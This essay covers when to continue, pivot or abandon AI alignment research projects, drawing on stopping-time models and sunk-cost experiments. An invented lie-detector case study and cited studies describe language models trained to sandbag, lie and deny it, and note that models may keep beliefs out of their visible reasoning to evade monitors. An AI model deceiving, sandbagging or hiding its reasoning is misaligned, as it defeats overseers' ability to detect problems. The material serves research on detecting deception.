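# Deciding When to Continue, Pivot or Abandon an Alignment Research Project

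## Why alignment projects are hard to judge in progress

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it consists of experiments on language models, in which researchers train a model, test it, or examine its internal activity for signs of problems such as deception. Measuring success is itself an open problem. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats turning alignment's conceptual problems into measurable tasks as a separate research area.

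At any review of such a project, a researcher can continue, change course, pause or stop. Continuing makes sense only if it is a better use of the coming months than any alternative. In *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit*, Drake reports that Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, sees persisting and quitting as a single choice, because choosing one means rejecting the other. A researcher may therefore be right to leave a project that is going tolerably well for a better one, or to spend another month on a disappointing project when there is no better option. Mathematicians have derived stopping formulas for simplified versions of this choice, and psychologists have studied why people get it wrong. But a researcher also has to know how the project is going, which is often unclear in alignment.

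Discussions of the decision use a handful of terms:

- A *project* is a bounded piece of research with one main question, usually weeks to months long. A three-month test of whether a monitor can catch a coding model that cheats is a project.
- A *research programme* is a set of projects that rest on the same central idea, usually over years. The term comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* sets out, scientists protect a "hard core" of central claims and revise the assumptions around it. The attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks completely is an example.
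- A *pivot* is a change of question, method or goal that keeps some of the people, skills or results. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, describes its own pivot from complete reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems.
- A *kill criterion* is a condition, written down in advance, that ends the project or forces a review if it holds on a set date. "If the monitor still misses half the cheating on 1 March, we stop" is one.
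- A *time-box* is a fixed period for a piece of work, after which continuing needs a fresh decision: two weeks of open-ended exploration, for instance.
- A *sunk cost* is time or money already spent that no choice can recover, such as last month's computing bill. Duke, discussing California's high-speed rail line with Deloitte, called waste "a forward-looking problem".
- An *opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. Four more weeks on the monitor cost whatever the same person would have achieved in four weeks on the next-best project.

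### What makes alignment different

Most sciences correct their mistakes eventually. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. The physicists had little evidence for it, but repeated testing made up for their poor judgement, and they gave it up after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Testing corrects mistakes less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment is in a worse position still. Researchers can make a model more capable by training it, scoring it, adjusting and repeating, but they cannot release a very capable model to see whether it causes serious harm. They must rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then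 judge how much the results imply about the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues class this judgement, along with the choice between research directions, among the tasks at which people are systematically unreliable, so the decision to continue or stop a project is also hard to check.

The systems that alignment researchers are most concerned about may not exist yet. Google DeepMind's team expects future models to differ so much from today's that researchers can rarely study the real goal directly. The team therefore uses *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for that goal. It considers a proxy task good if success would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the goal. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now" in a model's written reasoning, could top a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie.

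Many researchers also believe they face a deadline. Google DeepMind's team takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, will arrive within two to five years, so it particularly values work that would produce useful results in that time. Carlsmith worries in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that if AI systems begin to speed up AI development, human safety researchers will be too few and too slow to keep up. On that view, an extra three months is a long time to spend on a project. Someone who expects AGI in thirty years can wait longer after seeing the same results, so two competent people may disagree about whether to stop a project even when they agree on everything its experiments have found.

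Models and benchmarks can become outdated while a project is under way. Many of the models that researchers have trained to misbehave, to test detection methods, derive from Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that one public index now ranks Llama 3.3 70B below Qwen 3.5 2B Reasoning, which has about a thirty-fifth as many parameters. Researchers must also rework benchmarks for particular models as the tasks become too easy, according to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

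This difficulty can be overstated. Carlsmith thinks that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and that conceptual work is harder to evaluate because the main check is other people thinking about it. Anthropic notes that many alignment failures already have public benchmarks, such as MASK for deception. But benchmark results can be ambiguous. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a MASK item to illustrate that a model that deceives in a fictional scenario may only be following an instruction to play a part. Researchers can easily check the score on such a test, but they can't as easily check what it implies about a future model that deceives for its own ends, and a decision about the next three months depends on both.

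### Five reasons for poor progress

A failed test does not show what caused the failure. The physicist Pierre Duhem observed that scientists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone, because they also rely on assumptions about their instruments and the rest of the world (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). A wrong prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory implied, astronomers blamed an unseen planet and in 1846 found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit and named the missing planet Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the anomaly.

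For an alignment project, five reasons for poor progress are worth separating, because they call for different responses:

| Reason | Response |
|---|---|
| The idea is false | Stop, or pivot to a different idea |
| The implementation is broken | Repair it and run the test again before deciding anything |
| The measure does not track the goal | Replace the measure, or pause until a better one exists |
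| The work is sound but too slow | Shrink the question, add people, or hand the work to someone with more time |
| The result no longer matters | Stop, even if the experiments are going well |

Slow progress at the start of a project may not be a sign of a problem. Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, says that junior researchers often feel stuck because they think they should already have a clear hypothesis, but that it is normal not to have one early on.

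### An invented lie detector at week six

Suppose that two researchers give themselves twelve weeks to build a lie detector for language models. They use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property, here lying. They train the probe on *prompted* lies by instructing the model to answer some trivia questions honestly and others falsely, and recording its activity each time. They mainly want to know whether the probe also detects lies that a model has learned in training, since a dangerous model would not be lying on request. To find out, they fine-tune (further train) a copy of the model to do badly on chemistry questions on purpose and to deny this when asked.

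They measure *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels as honest. Guessing would score 0.50. They hope to reach 0.80 on the fine-tuned copy by week twelve, and their kill criterion requires a review if the score is below 0.70 at week six. At week six, the probe scores 0.84 on new prompted lies and 0.55 on the fine-tuned copy.

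This project is invented, but real detectors have shown the same pattern. Cooney and colleagues tested three that rely on a model's internal activity or on the probabilities it gives to answers. Each detector's median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on 13 models that the team had trained to hide something.

Perhaps the idea is false, and models have no general signal of lying that a linear probe can detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this. It scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. A single universal probe improved the AUC by only 0.032, whereas matching probes to particular types of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. A check that Cooney and colleagues ran would help the two researchers.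 They took one of their trained behaviours, a hidden belief about the user's gender, and produced it by prompting instead. Two detectors still did little better than chance, so training could not fully explain their failure on this kind of lie. A third, applied as the model answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning had caused its failure. If the two researchers' probe also failed on prompted lies about chemistry, the case for a universal detector would be weak, and a pivot to one specific type of lie would make more sense than six more weeks of tuning.

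But the same 0.55 could come from a mistake in the set-up. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only on the ally conversations scored an AUC of 0.006 on the rival ones, close to the worst possible score. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same recorded activity, so a score that makes a model look as if it has hidden the truth can coexist with information that a better-fitted probe recovers easily. With allies, the true answer and the answer the game requires are always identical, so the first probe could have been detecting either one. This confusion may not explain the whole gap, because the second probe was also fitted on twice as many examples and may have picked up a leftover copy of the bit from the prompt.

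Smaller choices also affect results. Natarajan and colleagues attribute 70.6% of the variance in probe performance to the choice of prompts. Results also depend on the cut-off above which a probe's score counts as a lie. One detector in the study by Cooney and colleagues had an AUC of 0.75 on trained liars, so it ranked many lies above honest answers, but its balanced accuracy at the cut-off was only 0.52. Errors of this type can also make a method look better than it is. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calibration code behind an influential earlier probe, the share of lies it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

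A probe that reports no lie may instead be correct, and the label wrong. The chemistry model is lying only if it still "knows" that it is underperforming, and it may have learned only to give bad answers and a standard denial. In a similar example from Smith and colleagues, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One version, trained to believe that its user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time.

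The 0.84 is equally suspect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on examples in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In one set, the model was told to answer in square brackets, but the true answer was in round brackets and the false one was in square brackets. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests, and many were detecting things like obedience to instructions. A simple new probe passed all three, so these failures do not rule out the whole approach. The two researchers would need a better test model and better examples. If they could not produce a model that lies convincingly, pausing would be reasonable. Google DeepMind's team accepts that one might leave lie detection alone until more natural examples turn up.

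The project may instead be working, but slowly. Suppose the score on the fine-tuned copy was 0.49 in week three and has risen by 0.02 a week since, as the researchers added other models trained to lie to the probe's training data. Cooney and colleagues consider such variety a promising way to make detectors more robust. At this rate the probe would reach 0.80 between weeks eighteen and nineteen, more than six weeks after the project is due to end. Each new lying model also takes a lot of work. To make theirs, Cooney and colleagues wrote a description of the hidden behaviour, generated about 2,000 questions, had a second model edit the answers, and then fine-tuned and checked the result. The researchers could settle for detecting one behaviour by week twelve, or ask for the extra weeks and explain why this project is a better use of them than their other options.

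Finally, a working probe might no longer be worth having. Cooney and colleagues also gave the transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, to another language model and asked it to judge whether the models were lying. This judge reached 0.82 on the trained liars, above the invented project's target, without access to internal activity. The comparison favours the judge because the team had kept only cases where the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. More capable models may learn to keep such beliefs out of their written reasoning, and a probe could still be useful then. However, Cooney and colleagues doubt that work specific to lie detection is a better use of effort than developing stronger tests for auditing models in general. The two researchers already have the transcripts and could run a judge model on them in about a day, so this is the quickest of the five explanations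 to check, and a sensible one to check before spending a fortnight on the probe's code.

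## Mathematical models of when to stop

A one-day check should come before two weeks of debugging if both are equally likely to settle the question. The choice is harder when the quick check probably won't settle it and the slow one probably will. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have solved simplified versions of this problem and related ones: in what order to try the parts of a project, how to choose between competing ideas, how long to wait for a breakthrough, and whether a pilot is worth running. The models all assume that the probabilities and payoffs are known, but alignment researchers have to guess them. The formulas are therefore more useful for finding out which quantities matter than for deciding exactly when to stop.

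### Which part to try first

Some projects fail if any one of their parts fails. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends starting such projects with the part that yields the most information per unit of time. According to Steinhardt, starting with the easiest part is tempting but often led to a lot of wasted work when the hard part turned out to have a fundamental obstacle. The essay gives two ways to calculate information per unit of time and applies both to one example, with an easy task that takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success and a hard task that takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance.

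One method assumes that the researcher learns only at the end of a task whether it has failed. Starting with the easy task gives a 10% chance of saving the hard task's 240 minutes, or 24 minutes on average. Starting with the hard task gives a 60% chance of saving the easy task's 30 minutes, or 18 minutes on average, so the easy task should come first.

The other method assumes that a failure can show itself at any minute, and is equally likely in each minute that the task has survived so far. If a task of length T succeeds with probability p, its failure rate is then

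ln(1/p) / T

which is about 0.0035 a minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one. Now the hard task should come first.

The methods disagree because they differ on when bad news arrives. If failure shows only at the end, a doomed hard task always costs the full four hours. If it can show at any minute, the hard task takes about 157 minutes on average, because many attempts end early. The average length of the whole attempt, in minutes, is as follows:

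| | Easy task first | Hard task first |
|---|---|---|
| Failure shows only at the end | 246 | 252 |
| Failure can show at any minute | 170 | 169 |

Choosing the right order saves six minutes at most, whereas seeing failures early saves more than an hour. Steinhardt likewise expects a larger gain from *de-risking*, which means finding a quick way to become confident that each part is feasible before completing any of them. Someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and inspect them before building the rest. Someone whose system has a hard-to-build component can first substitute a version that uses information it shouldn't have, such as the test data, to see how well the whole system could do at best. This substitution helps less if the difficult component is the main source of doubt.

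Steinhardt prefers the failure rate for projects with many parts because a researcher can sort the parts by it, whereas comparing every possible order by time saved soon becomes impractical. But the time-saved method also reduces to a sort, because comparing neighbouring tasks shows that the best order ranks them by (1 − p)/T, the chance of failure divided by the duration. The two rankings nearly agree when failure is unlikely and diverge when success is unlikely. In the lie-detector project, suppose that the one-day comparison with a judge model has a 30% chance of showing that the probe is pointless, and that ten days of debugging have a 50% chance of achieving nothing. The comparison with the judge model comes first under either method, by a wide margin.

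The evidence that this way of working helps comes from one person's experience. Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before adopting it and then completed a project every four months on average, but says that other changes also contributed.

### Which idea to pursue next

Often a researcher needs only one of several ideas to work. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, pictured the choice as a row of closed boxes. Each contains an unknown reward V and costs c to open. The searcher, whom he called Pandora, opens boxes one at a time for as long as she likes, but keeps only the best reward she has found. For each box he defined a *reservation value* z, the certain reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. Ignoring delays, it solves

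c = E[max(V − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the reward exceeds z, counted as zero when it doesn't. Pandora should always open the unopened box with the highest z, and stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the z of every box still closed.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) works through an example that translates easily into research. Suppose a researcher already has a method worth 10 and two untested ideas, each costing 1 to test. Idea A has a one in two chance of being worth 14, idea B has a one in five chance of being worth 18, and either is worth nothing if it fails. Each idea's index, z, is the value of an existing method at which the expected gain from testing the idea equals the cost. For A, ½ × (14 − z) = 1 gives z = 12. For B, ⅕ × (18 − z) = 1 gives z = 13. Both indices exceed 10, so the researcher should keep going and test B first,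 since its index is higher.

Starting with B is surprising because A looks better in most respects. A's average value after costs is 6, against 2.6 for B, and A would be the right choice if there were time for only one test. With time for both, starting with B yields 11.4 on average and starting with A yields 11.3. If B succeeds the search is over, and if it fails A is still available. For an idea that yields R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the formula reduces to z = R − c/p. How far an outcome falls below z doesn't affect z, since the researcher would never choose that outcome. Weitzman concluded that options with a low probability of a high payoff are prime candidates for early investigation. The conclusion depends on being able to go back to the safer option afterwards.

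Most projects reveal their worth gradually, and the *Gittins index* extends the same comparison to such options. The classic case is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and learns about a machine, as well as collecting its payout, each time he plays it. A machine's index is the guaranteed payment that would leave the gambler indifferent between accepting it and playing at least once more, with the freedom to stop later. If the machines are independent, always playing the one with the highest index is optimal. The index of a closed box in Pandora's problem is its reservation value.

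A project's index depends only on that project's state. Disappointing results lower it, and a researcher should switch when it falls below the index of the best alternative, even if the project still has some value. This rule formalizes opportunity cost. The proof also requires that idle options do not change and that the researcher advances one option at a time. Outside those conditions the index may no longer be optimal, though Scully and Terenin give several examples in which it still performs well. *Exploit or Explore?* found that the scientific laboratories it examined took the value of exploration into account when allocating resources.

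### How long to wait for a breakthrough

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) models projects that show no visible progress until something works. In a simple version of the model, a project is either infeasible and never succeeds, or feasible and produces a breakthrough at a known rate λ, so the chance of a breakthrough in a short interval dt is λ × dt.

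Let p be the researcher's current probability that the project is feasible. If the interval passes without a breakthrough, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

p(1 − λ dt) / (1 − pλ dt)

Subtracting p and letting the interval shrink gives the speed at which the belief falls:

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p)

It is easier to work with the odds, p/(1 − p), which silence multiplies by e^(−λt) over a period t.

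Now let a breakthrough be worth V and let work cost c a month. Working through the next short interval costs c × dt and has a chance pλ × dt of earning V. If no breakthrough comes, the belief will be lower and the following interval will be a worse bet than this one. There is therefore no reason to go on at a loss in the hope that prospects will improve. The researcher should continue while pλV is greater than c and stop when

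pλV = c, or p = c/(λV)

Suppose the starting belief is 0.5, λ is 0.25 a month, V is 12 and c is 1. A month of work on a feasible project has about a 22% chance of producing the breakthrough. The stopping belief is 1/(0.25 × 12), or 1/3. The belief reaches 1/3 when the odds have fallen from 1 to 1/2, which takes ln(2)/0.25, or about 2.8 months.

The value V has to include everything that a breakthrough makes possible. In the full model of Keller and colleagues, a good option keeps producing rewards after its first success, and their stopping belief matches the formula above only if V includes those later rewards. A researcher who counts one publication but not the follow-up work it would make possible will stop too early.

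Stopping at the right time still means abandoning some good projects. Of 100 projects like the one in the example, 50 are infeasible, 25 succeed within 2.8 months, and 25 are feasible but have not yet produced a breakthrough when the researcher stops. A third of the 75 abandoned projects would eventually have worked. If another group later succeeds with one of them, that alone is not evidence of a bad decision.

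The exact date matters less than the derivation might suggest. The table gives the average net value of the same project under different limits, with the researcher stopping earlier if the breakthrough comes:

| Stop after | Average net value |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.57 |
| 2.8 months | 0.61 |
| 4 months | 0.53 |
| 6 months | 0.11 |
| 12 months | −2.20 |

Reviewing the project at three months would do almost as well as the exact optimum, but committing to a full year would turn a worthwhile project into a losing one.

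### Paying for one stage at a time

Sometimes a researcher can test whether a project is feasible instead of waiting for evidence. Suppose a pilot costs 1 and reveals whether a project is feasible, which has a 20% chance. The main study costs 5 and returns 20 if the project is feasible. Committing to both stages at the outset costs 6 and returns 4 on average, a loss of 2. Running the pilot and continuing only if it succeeds gives −1 + 0.2 × (20 − 5), an average gain of 2.

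The difference of 4 is the *option value* of being able to decide later. The pilot has an 80% chance of failing, and stopping at that point saves the 5 that the main study would have required. Economists call such opportunities *real options*, by analogy with financial options, which give their owner the right but not the obligation to buy something. The researcher gains only by actually stopping when the pilot fails, and one who always finds a reason to continue still loses 2 on average.

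The pilot also has to be informative. If it passes every feasible project but also half of the infeasible ones, the extra spending on those averages 2 and eliminates the gain. This is a serious concern when the pilot is a proxy task, because success on it may not lead to success on the real goal.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, extend the idea to a project with many small stages, all of which the researcher must complete before receiving any benefit. At any point the remaining work has an expected cost C, and the final benefit has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. They assume that the benefit is normally distributed, that σ shrinks in proportion to C as the work proceeds, and that it is possible to stop at any moment. Continuing is then worthwhile if

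C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ equals C, for example, the researcher should continue as long as the expected benefit is at least about 30% of the remaining cost. With work costing 4 still to do, an expected benefit of 1.2 would be enough. If σ is more than about 1.25 times C, it is worth continuing even when the expected benefit is zero. The researcher would pay for the next stage to see whether the news improves, and would finish only if it did. Roberts and Weitzman acknowledge that little is known about how fast uncertainty really falls in research, so the percentages are much less secure than the general point that an uncertain project deserves more patience than its average suggests.

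### Adding a deadline

In the breakthrough model, a deadline does not necessarily change the stopping point. If the prize stays worth 12 through the last day, a researcher with a year still stops after 2.8 months, while one with two months works until the deadline.

The stopping point does move if a result needs time to become useful, for instance because other people have to build it into their systems before a certain date. Suppose the prize starts at 12 and falls by 1 each month, so that a breakthrough after a year is worth nothing. The researcher now stops when p × 0.25 × (12 − t) = 1, which happens after about 1.8 months, at a belief of 0.39. This is a month earlier than without the deadline, even though the deadline is still ten months away.

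Deadlines also weaken the case for a pilot. *Now Or Never* (Rötzer, 2015) describes the standard expectation that the value of an option to invest in research gradually vanishes as the end date approaches. In the two-stage example, it can vanish all at once. If the pilot takes one month and the main study takes five, a researcher with only five months left would have to run them at the same time. That means committing to both from the start, so the project is no longer worth starting.

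When there are several ideas to choose from, the safer ones become better choices as the time left gets shorter. If there is time for only one more test, idea A should be tested rather than idea B, and Weitzman expected a binding time limit to favour safer ideas more generally.

A deadline can give a researcher reason to return to an idea she has already given up. In *On Risk and Time Pressure*, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) study an entrepreneur who must reach a milestone by a fixed date. She can work on her initial idea, which may be fundamentally flawed, or look for an alternative, which she would then need time to turn into a solution. If she is optimistic about the initial idea and has plenty of time, she should start with it, then look for an alternative, and return to the initial idea if she hasn't found one. By then an alternative would come too late to develop, but the initial idea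 could still succeed at any moment.

The researcher goes back to her initial idea only if she has a deadline, an alternative takes time to develop, and effort lowers her payoff. If any of these conditions is missing, she switches at most once. Carnehl and Schneider also find that an earlier deadline can make her look for alternatives sooner, because with more time she is tempted to gamble on the initial idea first. For the same reason, more confidence in that idea at the start can lower her overall chance of success.

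### How well the assumptions fit research

Nobody knows the probability that an alignment project is feasible, and the models' stopping times are sensitive to it. In the breakthrough example, a researcher who initially puts the probability at 40% should stop after 1.2 months, while one who puts it at 70% should stop after 6.2 months. Steinhardt says the essay's probabilities are made up and uses rough categories in practice. Time estimates are easier to improve. With practice, Steinhardt's are wrong by about 30% on average, though some errors are much larger.

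It can help to calculate how confident someone must have been at the start to justify continuing now. With the other numbers unchanged, that starting probability is about 51% after three months without results and about 69% after six. Two people who can't agree on a starting probability may still agree that it was below 69%.

Research ideas are also rarely independent. Suppose two lie-detection probes both rely on the premise that models have a general internal signal of lying. The premise has a 50% chance of being true, and if it is true, each probe has a 60% chance of working. Before any tests, each probe therefore has a 30% chance. If the first probe fails, the probability of the premise drops to 29% and the second probe's chance drops to 17%. A researcher who treats the probes as separate boxes will keep opening boxes for too long. Steinhardt once spent months on different approaches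 to a problem before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, which the data could have shown him after a couple of weeks. When ideas share a premise, testing it directly is probably the best first step. Weitzman thought it plausible that a box whose contents are highly correlated with those of other boxes should be opened earlier, other things being equal, but he saw no simple rule for how much earlier.

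Projects can also be negatively correlated. *Managing Multiple Research Projects* (Francetich, 2015) considers two projects of which exactly one can succeed, such as proving a conjecture and finding a counterexample. Each month without a proof makes it more likely that a counterexample exists. If research is cheap enough, or the researcher patient enough, a researcher who has gone a long time without success on the favoured project does best to add the other while continuing the first. If research is expensive and the researcher impatient, working on both is never worthwhile, and a long enough period without success on one is a reason to abandon the research altogether.

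Failure may mean either that the approach was wrong or that the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) analyses a solver who can spend resources to think of new approaches and does not know how quickly a valid one would succeed. A solver who knew the difficulty would give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it. Under the best policy for unknown difficulty, the solver returns to abandoned approaches. In one example, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06, then on a second until 2.12, then divides effort between the two until 2.25 before thinking of a third.

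The failure of the second approach makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the earlier failure of the first approach is weaker evidence against that approach. Wu notes that the first approach's expected rate of success still falls. It becomes more attractive only relative to looking for a new idea, because the value of a new idea falls further.

The models mostly treat the payoff as fixed, although newer AI models can make a result worthless before the project ends. They also assign no value to a failed project, although it may leave behind code, skills and knowledge of what does not work. If each month of work in the breakthrough example also teaches the researcher something worth 0.4 to later projects, the net monthly cost falls to 0.6 and the stopping point moves from 2.8 months to 5.5. Such benefits are easy to exaggerate, and the figure should include only learning that the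 next-best project would not have provided.

Keller and colleagues find that when several groups can learn from each other's results, each has an incentive to let the others experiment. In the symmetric equilibrium of their model, every group stops at the same level of confidence in the project as a researcher working alone, although cooperating groups would continue until their confidence was lower. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2024) describes a similar gap between individual and collective incentives for research far from what is already known. Such a discovery may have little immediate use, but it guides later researchers who work on the questions in between. Carnehl and Schneider conclude that a patient funder should encourage these projects when the cost of research is neither very low nor very high. A funder may therefore have reason to support a project that its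 own team would choose to abandon.

### When the models favour persistence

The simplest reason to continue is a large payoff relative to the monthly cost. If V in the breakthrough example is 24 instead of 12, the stopping belief falls to 1/6 and the researcher should wait 6.4 months before stopping. Halving the cost has the same effect, so a researcher with no good alternative should persist considerably longer than one with another strong idea to pursue.

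A lack of results should also count only if a breakthrough was possible. Someone who spends the first month building infrastructure learns almost nothing about feasibility from having no results, so the 2.8 months should start when the experiments do. Time spent on an experiment with a bug that would have hidden any effect shouldn't count either. This excuse is easy to abuse, so it makes sense to write down in advance which result would start the 2.8 months.

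Projects with visible stages can be worth continuing late on, even after bad news. Suppose a project began with an expected cost of 10 and an expected benefit of 12. The researchers have spent 8, the remaining cost is 2, and the expected benefit has dropped to 3. They would never have started had they known the project as a whole would lose money. Finishing is still right, because the 8 cannot be recovered and spending 2 more is expected to return 3, unless something else would return more for the same 2. An outsider could easily mistake this decision for the sunk cost fallacy.

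Whether six weeks without results are a reason to stop depends partly on which model describes the project. If success would come as a single breakthrough, each week without one lowers the odds of success. If the team has been completing necessary stages, those weeks have reduced the work remaining and may have strengthened the case for continuing. Researchers can make disagreement less likely by deciding beforehand which completed stages would count as progress.

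The case for persisting with a problem can be much stronger than the case for persisting with any one approach to it. In Wu's model, a solver who knows that even a hard version of the problem is solvable never stops generating new approaches, and puts more effort into the existing ones each time before adding another. If the problem might be impossible, only a limited number of approaches are worth trying. The model penalizes the solver for new ideas but not for effort, and gives the solver nothing else to work on. An alignment researcher usually has other work, and has to weigh the chance that the next approach succeeds against what the same months would achieve on that work.

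## Experiments on why people persist too long or quit too early

In the stopping formulas, money and time already spent matter only as evidence about the remaining work. People often give them more weight than that, which psychologists call the *sunk-cost effect*. It is one cause of *escalation of commitment*, in which people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. Most experiments present a failing project and record who keeps funding it. This design can detect people persisting too long, but not people quitting too early.

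### The founding experiments and their replications

Research on escalation began when Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive splitting a company's research money between two divisions. Some students chose which division to fund, while others read that someone else had already chosen. All of them then learned how that division had performed and decided how much of a further $20 million to give it. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million, while the other groups gave about $9 million on average. Staw argued that people who feel responsible for a bad decision invest more to prove it right.

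Recent attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed success. Białek and colleagues (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) obtained mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for Staw. The effect of personal responsibility is therefore much less certain than its fame suggests.

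The best-known field experiment is in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). The first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre were randomly charged the full $15, $2 less or $7 less, and six who were buying as couples were excluded. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Everyone had already paid, so the price should not have affected whether a play was worth attending. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

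Even the first-half result is weak. Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, neither comparison would have reached the usual 5% threshold.

Their aircraft scenario produced a far larger effect. Participants imagined running a company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 participants, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the research funds. When Arkes and Blumer asked another group whether to spend $1 million on the same idea if nothing had been invested yet, only 10 of 60 said yes.

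Other participants estimated the plane's chance of financial success, and the average was 41% among those who had already invested and 34% among those who had not. This is a problem for the stopping formulas, which use the researcher's own estimate of success as an input.

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 effect sizes from studies published between 1976 and 2013. They separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about spending more to finish a project. They found clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect overall, but its size depended on the type of decision. In decisions about use, the effect faded with time. Deciding whether to continue a research project is a decision of the second type, so the theatre experiment is a poor guide to it even if the experiment's result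 is sound.

Some studies are clear exceptions. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game in which players searched islands for treasure, and most ignored what it had cost to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging there.

### Why people persist

The original explanation was self-justification. According to *Vicarious entrapment*, people want to see themselves positively, so when bad news about a decision threatens that view, they invest more in the hope of showing they were right. Arkes and Blumer found only mixed support for this. When they described the aircraft company in the third person, the share of people who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%, as the theory predicts. But in a scenario about two ski trips booked for the same weekend, people favoured the more expensive trip about equally often whether they had paid for the trips or won them.

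*The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* reports eight experiments, with 6,076 participants in total, that found sunk-cost effects even when someone else had borne the cost. The participants had no earlier decision of their own to defend, so self-justification can't be the whole explanation.

Another explanation uses prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's description of how people value gains and losses. The theory holds that each dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Someone who is already $10 million down would barely feel the loss of another million, but would feel great relief at winning the money back. Stopping also turns a possible loss into a certain one, which people particularly dislike. Arkes and Blumer thought the theory described their results well but did not explain why writing off money is so unpleasant.

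One proposed explanation is that people hate to appear wasteful. In one scenario, a person has cooked two identical television dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, and can eat only one. Most participants had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three later studies of this idea and replicated two. But persistence may not depend on waste. In an experiment reported in *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people were more likely to persist after investing effort even when stopping would waste nothing.

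People may also persist because they are close to finishing. The aircraft scenario cannot separate this from the effect of sunk costs, because the participants who had spent the money were also 90% of the way to a finished plane. Roth and colleagues note that some researchers think studies have often confused the two. Favouring a nearly finished project is reasonable when it's because little work remains, as in the staged example where spending 2 was expected to return 3. But both groups in the aircraft scenario faced roughly the same remaining bill, so participants who continued because they were nearly finished were spending money to finish for its own sake.

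In the experiments on waste-free persistence, people unexpectedly persisted more when they believed that a partner could see their decisions. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, used meta-analysis to compare the main theories of escalation. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, takes their results to mean that escalation covers several behaviours, from protecting one's image to lacking information, and that some are more rational than others. A researcher who understands the sunk-cost fallacy may still keep a project going because a supervisor or funder is watching.

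### When past spending should count, and when people stop too early

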